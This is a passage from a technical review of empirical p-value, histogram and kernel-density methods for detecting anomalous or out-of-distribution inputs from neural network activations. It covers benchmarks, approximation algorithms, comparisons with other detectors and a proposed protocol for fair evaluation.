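Akumu and colleagues keep a histogram for each unit and discard the activations. They use whichever of two standard binning rules gives more bins, up to a maximum of ten, not counting the separate bin for a very common value such as a ReLU unit's zero. Sturges' rule gives log₂n + 1 bins for n values. The Freedman–Diaconis rule sets the bin width to 2 × IQR / n^(1/3), where IQR (interquartile range) is the width of the middle half of the data.

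Activations in the same bin count as ties and get the same p-value range. For 500 reference values, Sturges' rule gives ten bins, so the maximum determines the result unless the most common value makes up a large share of the data.

Bins of equal width usually suit upper-tail tests, because the highest bins contain few values and so give narrow p-value ranges. But a single outlier can make the bins too wide to be useful. Suppose that 499 of 500 reference activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other is 100. Ten equal bins are then each 10 wide, and the first holds all 499 ordinary values. A new activation of 5 has a rank p-value of 2/501, or about 0.004, but its histogram range runs from 0.002 to 1.0. The Freedman–Diaconis rule would avoid this by using about 800 bins, but the limit is ten.

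### The benchmark

Akumu and colleagues measured memory use and running time on a version of ArtGAN, a network that generates paintings. They ran 500 reference inputs through it and recorded activations from up to 32,768 units, the full width of the chosen layer. They used a desktop computer with a six-core processor and 32 GB of memory. "Fitting" is the preparation done once, before the first new input. Ranking needs no fitting apart from sorting.

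| Units | Memory, ranks | Memory, histograms | Memory, KDE | Fitting, histograms | Fitting, KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 MB | 484 MB | 705 MB | 1.0 s | 88 s |
| 20,000 | 768 MB | 535 MB | 1,100 MB | 20.7 s | 2,067 s |
| 32,768 | 834 MB | 570 MB | 1,400 MB | 33.8 s | 2,371 s |

They also timed the computation of p-values with different shares of the reference data.

| Share of reference data | Ranks | Histograms | KDE |
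|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.024 s | 0.009 s | 32.9 s |
| 50% | 0.029 s | 0.009 s | 38.4 s |
| 100% | 0.033 s | 0.009 s | 44.2 s |

Akumu and colleagues conclude from these results that histograms use about 30% less memory than ranking and compute p-values up to four times as fast.

The memory figures include much more than the reference activations. For 500 inputs and 32,768 units, the activations take 65 MB as 32-bit numbers or 131 MB as 64-bit, far below the 834 MB measured. For 1,000 units they take at most 4 MB, yet ranking used 185 MB more than histograms. Most of the reported saving must therefore come from other differences between the programs, such as temporary copies or loaded software.

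The increase in memory from 1,000 to 32,768 units is more informative because it excludes the fixed overhead. It was 165 MB for ranking, 86 MB for histograms and about 700 MB for KDE, so histograms needed about half as much additional memory as ranking. In principle they could need much less, because ten-bin histograms for the whole layer would fit in about 3 MB. The potential saving also grows with the reference set, since a histogram stays the same size.

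The gap in speed between histograms and ranking is probably smaller than the measured ratio of almost four. With 500 reference values, searching a sorted column takes nine comparisons and searching ten bins takes four, so ranking should take about twice as long. The measured times may include sorting, which Akumu and colleagues did when they compared the new activations with the old ones, but an operator would sort only once.

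KDE's running times mostly reflect the software. Cutting the reference data by 80% saved only about a quarter of the time, which suggests that about 30 of the 44 seconds did not depend on the number of reference values. Fitting took about 72 milliseconds per unit, although a rule-of-thumb bandwidth requires only the standard deviation of 500 numbers. A slow search for the bandwidth could explain the long fitting time.

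### Accuracy and privacy of the histograms

Saving memory is useful only if the histograms detect anomalies as well as the full data do. Akumu and colleagues compared AUROCs on three tasks (recognising creative images, invalid molecules and adversarial digits) and found that histograms and ranking performed about equally well. The tests used 1,000 units for the two image tasks and 256 for the molecules. They included no AUROC for KDE, so the benchmark shows that this KDE program was slow, but not whether its p-values detect anomalies well enough to justify the running time.

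They also compared the distributions of histogram and rank p-values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The average gap was between 0.04 and 0.06, and the test's average p-value was between 0.51 and 0.97. They took this as evidence that the distributions are similar. However, with 500 values in each sample, the test would normally miss any gap below about 0.086, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the distributions are equal.

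The gaps are better evidence, and they are small for most purposes. They could still matter in the tail, because a gap of 0.05 is large compared with a false alarm rate of 0.01. Two methods can also have identical distributions of p-values but assign small p-values to different inputs.

Akumu and colleagues suggest that histograms protect privacy because the operator no longer keeps the original activations, but they did not test this with an attack. Histograms hide which activations came from the same input, which should make it harder to reconstruct that input. Sorting each column separately also hides this. A bin with a count of one still reveals that some reference input had an activation in that interval.

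Differential privacy is a measurable alternative that adds enough random noise that the published result barely depends on any one reference input. Wagner (2026) proves in *New Bounds for Kernel Sums via Fast Spherical Embeddings* that an operator can release a whole-layer density estimate with this guarantee if the reference set is large enough.

### Smaller reference sets and better software

The simplest way to speed up KDE is to use fewer reference inputs. Weiss and colleagues timed their whole-layer density score on 10,000 handwritten digits. On a laptop, scoring took 4.24 seconds with all the training images and 0.84 seconds with a random tenth of them. These times exclude fitting, and each comes from a single run. The speed-up is fivefold instead of tenfold, which would make sense if about half a second of each run did not depend on the size of the reference set. The earlier finding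 that detection barely suffers applies only to using half of the training images, which would take about 2.4 seconds by the same estimate.

Rewriting the program can help as much as shrinking the data. Weiss and colleagues' new code cut the time to compute the density score from 10 seconds to 4 on the laptop, without changing the results, but was no faster on a desktop. On the same desktop, the time for a related score based on nearest neighbours fell from 132 seconds to 4.

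In a later comparison on handwritten digits, Weiss and Tonella measured 152 seconds for class-conditional KDE, 60 for class-conditional Mahalanobis distances and 1 for the network's own confidence. Once fitted, the Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, so its computation per input does not grow with the reference set. For 2,048 units, one covariance matrix takes 17 MB.

Careless programming can also use up memory. Weiss and Tonella calculate that their nearest-neighbour score could need 98.3 GB at its peak for 60,000 reference images and 1,600 units, if eight processes each handle 32 inputs at once. Such a program stores every difference between every pair of vectors. A standard identity avoids this:

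‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y.

The program can compute all the products x·y as one matrix multiplication and store one number per pair. The distances for the same 256 inputs then take 61 MB, in addition to 384 MB for the reference activations.

Graphics processors are built for matrix multiplication. *Flash-SD-KDE* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and Winnicki, 2026) uses matrix multiplication to speed up a version of KDE that first shifts the reference points to reduce the error from smoothing. With a million reference points and 131,000 new ones, the whole calculation took 2.3 seconds on one graphics processor. On a smaller problem, the method was 3,300 times as fast as ordinary KDE in the scikit-learn software library. The points had only 16 dimensions, so these times do not carry over directly to a layer with thousands of units.

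### Faster density estimates

For a single unit, the operator can compute the KDE density once at 1,000 evenly spaced points and let the detector interpolate between them, instead of reading the reference values each time. The table for 2,048 units takes 8 MB, and each lookup takes only a few steps regardless of the size of the reference set. Tail areas can be tabulated the same way. If Akumu and colleagues had tabulated their curves, KDE would probably have computed its p-values about as fast as the histograms did.

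Tabulation is impossible for a whole layer, because even two points per unit would give 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations. Researchers have instead tried to approximate the sum over the reference vectors. Older methods arrange the vectors in a tree and skip branches that are too far away to matter. Karppa, Aumüller and Pagh (2021), in *DEANN*, note that these trees tend to fail in high dimensions.

Random Fourier features summarise the reference set instead. A Gaussian bump equals the average of many cosine waves in random directions. For each of several hundred directions, the operator stores the average sine and cosine over the reference set. The detector computes the sines and cosines for the new vector and combines them with the stored averages, so its running time does not depend on N.

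The original method takes about d/ε² steps to estimate the average bump height to within ε. *Random Fourier Features in Near-Linear Time* (Mahabadi, Silwal and Wagner, 2026) reduces this to about d + 1/ε² and proves that no method of this kind can do much better. With d = 2,048 units and ε = 0.05, that is about 2,400 steps instead of 800,000. Both figures omit constant and logarithmic factors, so the real reduction is smaller.

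Wagner points out that a random sample of about 1/ε² reference vectors gives the same kind of guarantee. A coreset, a subset chosen to preserve the density, also gives one. Karppa and colleagues observe that the best coresets are often random samples and so perform much like random sampling.

All these shortcuts limit the absolute error, which is a problem because anomalies have densities close to zero. In the earlier example of 128 rescaled units with Scott's bandwidth, a bump contributes only about 10⁻⁶³ at the typical distance between two ordinary vectors. An estimate accurate to 0.05 cannot distinguish densities this small. Random Fourier features can also return a negative density, whose logarithm is undefined. These shortcuts are useful only when the bandwidth is wide enough to give ordinary inputs densities well above ε.

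Limiting the relative error requires a larger sample. Karppa and colleagues show that a random sample needs about 1/(ε²τ) vectors to estimate a density of τ with a relative error of ε. For a density of one in a million and an error of 10%, that is about 100 million vectors, more than almost any reference set contains.

Hashing reduces this computation by sorting vectors into buckets so that nearby vectors are more likely to share one. The detector then works mainly with the vectors that contribute most to the density estimate. According to *Improved Algorithms for Kernel Matrix-Vector Multiplication Under Sparsity Assumptions* (2025), the number of steps is about d/(ε²μ^ρ), where μ is the smallest density of interest and ρ is less than 1. This number still rises as the density falls, so the most anomalous inputs take the longest to score accurately.

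The ideal hash would put two vectors in the same bucket with probability equal to the kernel's value for that pair. Gorodissky and Wagner (2026), in *Locality Sensitive Hashing for p-Exponential Kernels with Applications to Density Estimation*, constructed such hashes for kernels of the form exp(−distance/σ) when the data lie in a bounded region. They also proved that no such hash exists for the Gaussian kernels that most detectors use, so hashing a Gaussian density requires a less direct method.

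DEANN, the method of Karppa and colleagues, suits anomaly detection better. It uses a fast search program to find some of the new vector's nearest neighbours, computes their contributions exactly and estimates the rest from a random sample. If the neighbours account for 99% of the density, the random sample can be a hundred times smaller for the same accuracy. In wide layers, a few neighbours usually account for most of the density. The estimate is correct on average even when the search misses some neighbours, but on a single input a missed neighbour usually makes the estimate too low and may cause a false alarm.

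### Scoring inputs with histograms

Histograms can also replace the density itself. Moody and Usevitch (2025), in *Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms*, keep a histogram for every unit and score an input by

(1/d) Σ log Pⱼ(xⱼ),

where Pⱼ(xⱼ) is the share of ordinary activations of unit j in the same bin as the new one. A low score indicates an anomaly. Unlike a tail rank, this score can detect an activation in the gap between two clusters. An empty bin would make the score minus infinity, so the program has to give such bins a small positive share.

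The histograms were designed for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate curve for each connection and require the range of its inputs. The detector also works on ordinary networks. With 200 bins per unit, the histograms for the 512 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 take 0.4 MB, compared with 102 MB for the activations of 50,000 training images.

On unfamiliar images from six sources, the average AUROC was 0.931 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.805 for networks trained on CIFAR-100. A nearest-neighbour detector, which must store reference vectors, scored 0.922 and 0.817. Moody and Usevitch update their histograms from small batches during training, giving recent batches more weight, so they never have to build the full table of activations.

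### Language models

The reference set is much larger for language models because they process text as tokens (words or parts of words), and every token produces an activation vector in every layer. The OPT and Llama 3 models in the scanning experiments have 4,096 units per layer. A reference set of 1,000 texts with 1,000 tokens each contains a million vectors per layer.

| Method | Memory per layer | Work per token and layer |
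|---|---|---|
| KDE over the layer | 16.4 GB | 4.1 billion differences |
| Ranks in sorted columns | 16.4 GB | 82,000 comparisons |
| Ten-bin histograms | 0.3 MB | 16,000 comparisons |

In a model with 32 such layers, the activations take 524 GB and the histograms 11 MB. All the memory and computation figures in the table rise in proportion to the width of the layer.

Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 13 billion for the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. Each difference computed in KDE also takes about two operations, so exact KDE on a single layer would add about 60% to the operations needed to run the model. Applying it to 32 layers would take about twenty times as many operations as running the model. Computing ranks or histograms takes negligible work by comparison, and memory is the main obstacle to ranking.

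Exact KDE on one layer is still feasible with suitable hardware. *Fast and Scalable Mixed Precision Euclidean Distance Calculations Using GPU Tensor Cores* (2025) reports a program that computes distances between vectors of 4,096 numbers at about 153 trillion operations per second on an A100 graphics processor, 49% of its peak speed. At that rate, one processor could compare about 19,000 tokens per second with the million reference vectors. Using a random sample of 50,000 reference vectors instead would raise this to about 370,000 tokens per second. The program uses 16-bit numbers for part of the calculation, so very small distances may be inaccurate.

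Another option is to average the activations over all the tokens in a text, as image detectors average a channel over its positions. With 1,000 texts, this shrinks the reference set to 1,000 vectors and 16 MB per layer, but a short anomalous passage in a long text may hardly change the average. Keeping every token also adds less precision than the same number of independent samples would, because tokens from the same text are related. With a million tokens from 1,000 texts, a p-value of one in a million is therefore not a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate.

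## Detection accuracy, against each other and against other detectors

The most direct way to compare the two tests is to run both on the same activations and report an AUROC for each. Akumu and colleagues ran both but gave no AUROC for KDE. Hennhöfer and Preisach counted the anomalies each test caught, but applied the tests to other detectors' final scores, not to hidden activations.

For a single unit, the upper-tail p-value and the KDE tail area both fall as the activation rises, so they rank inputs in the same order except where there are ties. AUROC depends only on this order, so the two scores can differ in AUROC only because of ties, for example among activations above the largest reference value. The AUROC of the KDE density can differ much more, because the density is also low in gaps between clusters of reference activations.

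Tail areas and ranks can still give different results when combined across many units. With 999 reference values, the smallest possible rank p-value is 0.001, which adds 13.8 to Fisher's statistic. A KDE tail area of 10⁻¹⁰ adds 46, so one unit can outweigh several others. This improves detection if the anomaly strongly affects a few units, but worsens it if ordinary inputs also produce very small tail areas, as they do when a unit's activations have a longer tail than the kernels.

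### Why figures from separate papers do not match

Results from separate papers can't fill the gap, because the same detector can score very differently from one paper to the next. ASH, for example, sets small activations to zero, rescales the rest and computes a score from the resulting output. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.960 for ASH on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) reports 0.785 for the same type of network and training data, averaged over four collections.

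The choice of test images explains only part of the difference. Three collections appear in both averages, and Järve and colleagues report 0.735, 0.775 and 0.799 for them. Even with perfect scores on the other three, the average over six would be only 0.885. The rest of the difference must come from the trained networks, the detector's settings or how the images were prepared.

Studies of p-values and KDE also differ in the layers they use and the anomalies they look for. Haroush and colleagues computed p-values by ranking channels throughout a network, and looked for out-of-distribution images. Feinman and colleagues used KDE in the last hidden layer to look for adversarial examples, and trained their final classifier on such examples.

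Which of two detectors is more accurate can depend on whether one was trained on the attack being tested. *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Zheng and Hong, 2018) compares its own detector, which learns only from ordinary images, with one trained on a particular attack. On that attack, the attack-trained detector had an AUROC of 0.98 and the paper's detector had 0.81. On an attack new to both, the attack-trained detector fell to 0.49, no better than guessing, while the paper's detector had 0.88.

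### What the rival detectors assume

An empirical p-value needs only exchangeability to be valid. KDE also needs a density that changes little over the width of one kernel. Most other detectors assume more about the shape of the data, which lets them work with fewer reference inputs.

The Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to each class. In the standard version, which Müller and Hein (2025) set out in *Mahalanobis++*, each class c has its own mean μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The anomaly score of an activation vector z is the smallest value over all classes of

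(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

This assumes that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and vary in the same way in every class. The relative Mahalanobis variant also fits a single Gaussian to all the classes together and subtracts the distance under that Gaussian. This reduces the influence of directions in which all images vary.

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detector uses the distance from z to its k-th nearest reference vector. It assumes little more than KDE does. KDE adds up the contributions of nearby vectors using a fixed kernel width. k-NN instead fixes the number of neighbours, so its effective bandwidth adapts to each input. Unlike a unit-by-unit rank, both methods assume that the distance between whole activation vectors is meaningful.

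Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a flat sheet, doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block it gives eight times as many. Ma and colleagues estimate the dimension from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)].

Suppose k is 4 and one input has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, while another has them at 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. The k-NN score is 4 for both, but LID is 1.7 for the first and 10.5 for the second. The LID method assumes that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that an anomaly lies off it, where its neighbours are in many directions.

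A Gaussian mixture is a compromise between a single Gaussian and KDE. It models a class as a sum of several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance, and an input's score is its density under that sum. If every reference vector had its own narrow Gaussian, the mixture would be a kernel density estimate. Using only a few amounts to assuming that the class consists of that many bell-shaped clusters. Zheng and Hong's detector uses one mixture per class. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) fits its mixtures to the logarithms of ReLU activations, which assigns no density to negative activations.

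### Early comparisons with KDE

The first comparisons that included KDE date from 2017 and 2018. They used small networks and attacks of the time, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the AUROCs that Ma and colleagues measured for KDE and LID.

| Attack | MNIST, KDE | MNIST, LID | CIFAR-10, KDE | CIFAR-10, LID | SVHN, KDE | SVHN, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.781 | 0.969 | 0.649 | 0.824 | 0.704 | 0.976 |
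| BIM-A | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.684 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.876 |
| BIM-B | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| JSMA | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.865 | 0.951 |
| C&W | 0.952 | 0.992 | 0.914 | 0.989 | 0.874 | 0.976 |

LID did better in all 15 cases, but it probably had an advantage. It used one value from every stage of the network (26 for CIFAR-10), and a classifier trained on the same kind of attack learned how to weight them. KDE probably supplied only one value, from the last hidden layer, because Ma and colleagues built on Feinman's program.

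Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they trained both detectors on FGSM alone, LID's lead on CIFAR-10 shrank from 0.076 to 0.021 for Carlini–Wagner and from 0.101 to 0.042 for JSMA, but hardly changed for BIM-A. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) later found that LID was much less useful under conditions Ma and colleagues had not tested.

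Miller and colleagues set the bandwidth from training images, without using any attacked images. Their detector compares the density for the predicted class with the density for the most plausible other class, much as JTLA does with p-values. They then improved it further. The table shows the AUROC for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| KDE, predicted class only, last hidden layer | 0.827 |
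| KDE, predicted class and best alternative | 0.829 |
| The same, using two earlier layers as well | 0.857 |
| The same, with a mixture instead of KDE in the last hidden layer | 0.876 |
| Also weighted by how often the network confuses the classes | 0.924 |

Replacing KDE with a mixture helped less than either adding layers or using the confusion weights.

The second class made almost no difference here, but in a harder test on MNIST, where the ordinary test images included digits with random noise, using it along with the predicted class raised the AUROC of KDE from 0.783 to 0.920. A noisy 3 has low density because it is an unusual 3, but it doesn't resemble another digit as an adversarial example often does.

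The evidence on Carlini–Wagner images is contradictory. Feinman and colleagues found that 92% of the altered images had a lower density than their originals, but Miller and colleagues cite a separate evaluation on CIFAR-10 in which 80% had a higher density. Raghuram and colleagues note that detectors of this kind have often failed against attackers who know about them.

### KDE and newer density models on the same features

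Järve and colleagues fitted several density models to the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18. The most elaborate was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from activation vectors step by step and can then be used to calculate a density. In the table, "near" images resemble the training data and "far" images are very different from it. ImageNet-200 is a set of photographs in 200 classes. The detectors in the last three rows do not model the density directly.

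| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| One Gaussian | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Diffusion model | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| k-NN | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
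| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Network confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The diffusion model came close to the best detectors on CIFAR-10 but did worse than a single Gaussian on ImageNet-200. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. A different score, based on the model's errors in predicting noise, reached 0.81 and 0.86 on ImageNet-200. The diffusion model took about 200 minutes to train for each CIFAR collection and 1,130 minutes for ImageNet-200, while KDE took less than a minute to fit.

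KDE came last in every column, with an AUROC 0.25 to 0.42 lower than k-NN's. This is hard to explain, because with such narrow bandwidths (0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for the others), KDE should have performed much like k-NN.

One possible reason is that the standard k-NN detector first scales every activation vector to length one, and Järve and colleagues describe no such step for KDE. Another is numerical underflow, which would give most inputs the same score and leave the AUROC close to 0.5, as it was on ImageNet-200. Either way, these results are weak evidence against KDE in general.

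Scaling matters because density, unlike rank, depends on the units of measurement. Järve and colleagues show that an order-preserving transformation of the data can reverse which of two points has the higher density. Suppose a unit's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If we square all the activations, these two values become 0.01 and 0.81, and the density at the first is now nine times the density at the second, but their rank p-values do not change.

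### Where things stand on ImageNet

Most large-scale tests use ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance score highest in several recent comparisons, but only with a correction that Müller and Hein introduced.

The Mahalanobis detector works well on some networks and badly on others. One comparison used NINCO, a carefully checked set of unfamiliar photographs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images. The detector wrongly accepted 31.3% of the NINCO images with one network and 58.2% with another, although the second was the better classifier. In the second network, the lengths of the activation vectors varied far more than the fitted Gaussians allowed, and the spread also differed more from class to class. Short vectors got low anomaly scores whether or not the image was familiar. Plain single-colour images often produce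 short vectors, so they could pass as ordinary.

The correction, called Mahalanobis++, divides each vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians. It improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks. With the best network, it accepted 18.4% of NINCO images. KDE over a whole layer also depends on vector length, so the same step may help it. Müller and Hein say that nobody has yet made Gaussian mixtures work at this scale without changing how the network is trained.

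Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues published a harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026). They searched ImageNet's validation set for photographs that show none of its 1,000 classes, such as one of a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray. They found 655 and tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was best for six of the eight. Even the best combination of detector and classifier accepted 64.4% of these images at the threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ones.

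An error rate of 64.4% measured on 655 images has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points from chance alone. Rozumnyi and colleagues mention margins for two classifiers, on which the best detector led the next by 2.1 and 2.8 points. Each comparison used the same images for both detectors, which removes some of the chance variation, but the exact order of the leading detectors is still uncertain.

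A standard reference set can also contain anomalies. The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set, which researchers routinely treat as ordinary. If a detector flags 5% of the whole set and catches 35.6% of these images, about one in eleven of the images counted as false alarms is a real anomaly.

#### Rankings depend on the network

The best detector for one network may do poorly on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. No detector was best for all of them, according to a summary in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025). Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to a point, then fell slightly for training methods that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending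 pairs of images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran their own comparison of 22 scores, mostly on smaller collections. On convolutional networks, scores computed from the logits did best when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. As the images became less similar, scores based on class centres and class boundaries did better. On vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, scores that measure how badly a few principal components reconstruct the activations were often among the best. Mahalanobis++ was seldom among the best in these tests, but on ImageNet it was the best score in 34% of the comparisons, against 6% for the uncorrected version. The study's measures also penalise classification errors, so the figures are not AUROCs.

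They then tried to predict which scores would suit a network from the arrangement of its activations on training images, without using any anomalies. This worked when they moved from one convolutional design to another, but on 47 ImageNet networks it did about as well as picking the same number of scores at random.

k-NN also has more trouble with anomalies that resemble the training data. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that it detects textures much better than unfamiliar plants and animals, which lie close to the training data. This is partly because some training images have extreme activations and lie closer to the unfamiliar images than to ordinary ones. Capping the extreme values in the reference set reduced the error on the harder images. Capping might also help KDE, because an isolated reference vector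 raises the density around it.

These benchmarks do not show how the two baselines compare with other detectors. Neither the 21 detectors of Rozumnyi and colleagues nor the 22 scores of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include empirical p-values or KDE. The most similar method among the 21 is *Neuron Activation Coverage*, the method based on one histogram per unit. The main ImageNet comparison in *Catalyst* has no distance-based detector. All of these benchmarks use images. Rateike and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues tested rank-based methods in language models, but their results do not show how KDE would perform on the same activations.

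### Unusual activations and unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better score will not solve the problem. A detector based on hidden activations tests whether an input produces unusual activations, but the operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different source. A network that has only learned to tell cats from dogs need not represent what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.

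They give an example in which the two questions have different answers. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. Ranks and KDE would have the same difficulty.

To measure how common this is, they trained a linear classifier to separate ordinary from unfamiliar images using the last hidden layer of four ImageNet networks. Even though it was trained on examples of both kinds, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder collections of unfamiliar images from the ordinary ones. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on these features.

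A second problem is that most directions in the activation space are irrelevant to a given anomaly and add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the principal components that worked best for a particular set of unfamiliar images, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best components for one set made detection worse on others, so an operator who doesn't know what anomalies to expect can't tell which ones to keep.

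The argument is convincing for inputs whose activations really are the same as ordinary ones. But the claim about irreducible error is too strong, because the classifier was linear. If ordinary activations formed a ring and the anomalies lay in the middle, no straight line would separate them, but KDE would. The classifier also used only the last hidden layer, and Kim and colleagues found some adversarial examples much easier to detect in earlier layers.

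A result from Järve and colleagues helps show when density is the right score. The best possible detector ranks inputs by the density of anomalies divided by the density of ordinary inputs. If anomalies are equally likely everywhere in the space, this ratio depends only on the ordinary density, so ranking by low density gives the highest possible AUROC. The dogs do not meet this condition because their activations are concentrated where the cats' are.

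The objection concerns missed anomalies and the meaning of an alarm. It doesn't affect the false alarm guarantee of a conformal p-value, but an operator should read an alarm only as a sign of unusual activations, which may come from an uncommon but normal image, such as a photograph of a cat.

### A fair comparison

A study that uses either test as a baseline, or compares the two, could proceed as follows.

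1. **Use the same activations.** Every detector gets the same layers of the same networks. Whole-layer methods should run both with and without scaling the vectors to length one, since this step alone can change the ranking.
2. **Use the same ordinary data.** All detectors share one reference set and one separate calibration set, and the networks have been trained on neither.
3. **Tune without anomalies.** The bandwidth, the number of neighbours and the choice of layers depend only on ordinary inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned their scores in this way.
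4. **Change one thing at a time.** For single units, the study compares ranks, KDE tail areas and KDE densities, with the same formula to combine the units. Densities need rescaling first. For a whole layer, it compares KDE with k-NN and Mahalanobis++.
5. **Train several networks.** Each detector runs on at least five networks that started from different random weights.
6. **Check the anomalies.** The test includes both near and far images, and someone has looked through them for ordinary images that ended up there by mistake. Adversarial examples get separate results.
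7. **Report two measures.** One is the AUROC. The other is the share of anomalies missed when the threshold, set on the calibration set, allows 5% false alarms. The study also reports the actual false alarm rate on new ordinary inputs.

To keep the comparison fair, *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) gave every method the same number of training rounds and images. Repeated training also matters, because some detectors' results vary a great deal between runs. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, one detector's AUROC on far images for CIFAR-10 was 0.759 with a spread of 0.051. The benchmark gives no spread for ImageNet-1k, where training many networks takes a lot of compute.

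Weiss and colleagues found that the AUROC of KDE on MNIST varied between networks with a standard deviation of 0.014. With that much variation, the average over five networks has a standard error of about 0.006. Testing both detectors on the same five networks further reduces the uncertainty in their difference if they tend to do well or badly on the same networks.

The study should also state how it treats ordinary images that the network misclassifies. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier exclude these images when measuring out-of-distribution detection, so that flagging ordinary mistakes does not raise a score's measured accuracy. An operator cannot exclude them in practice, so the false alarm rate should include them.
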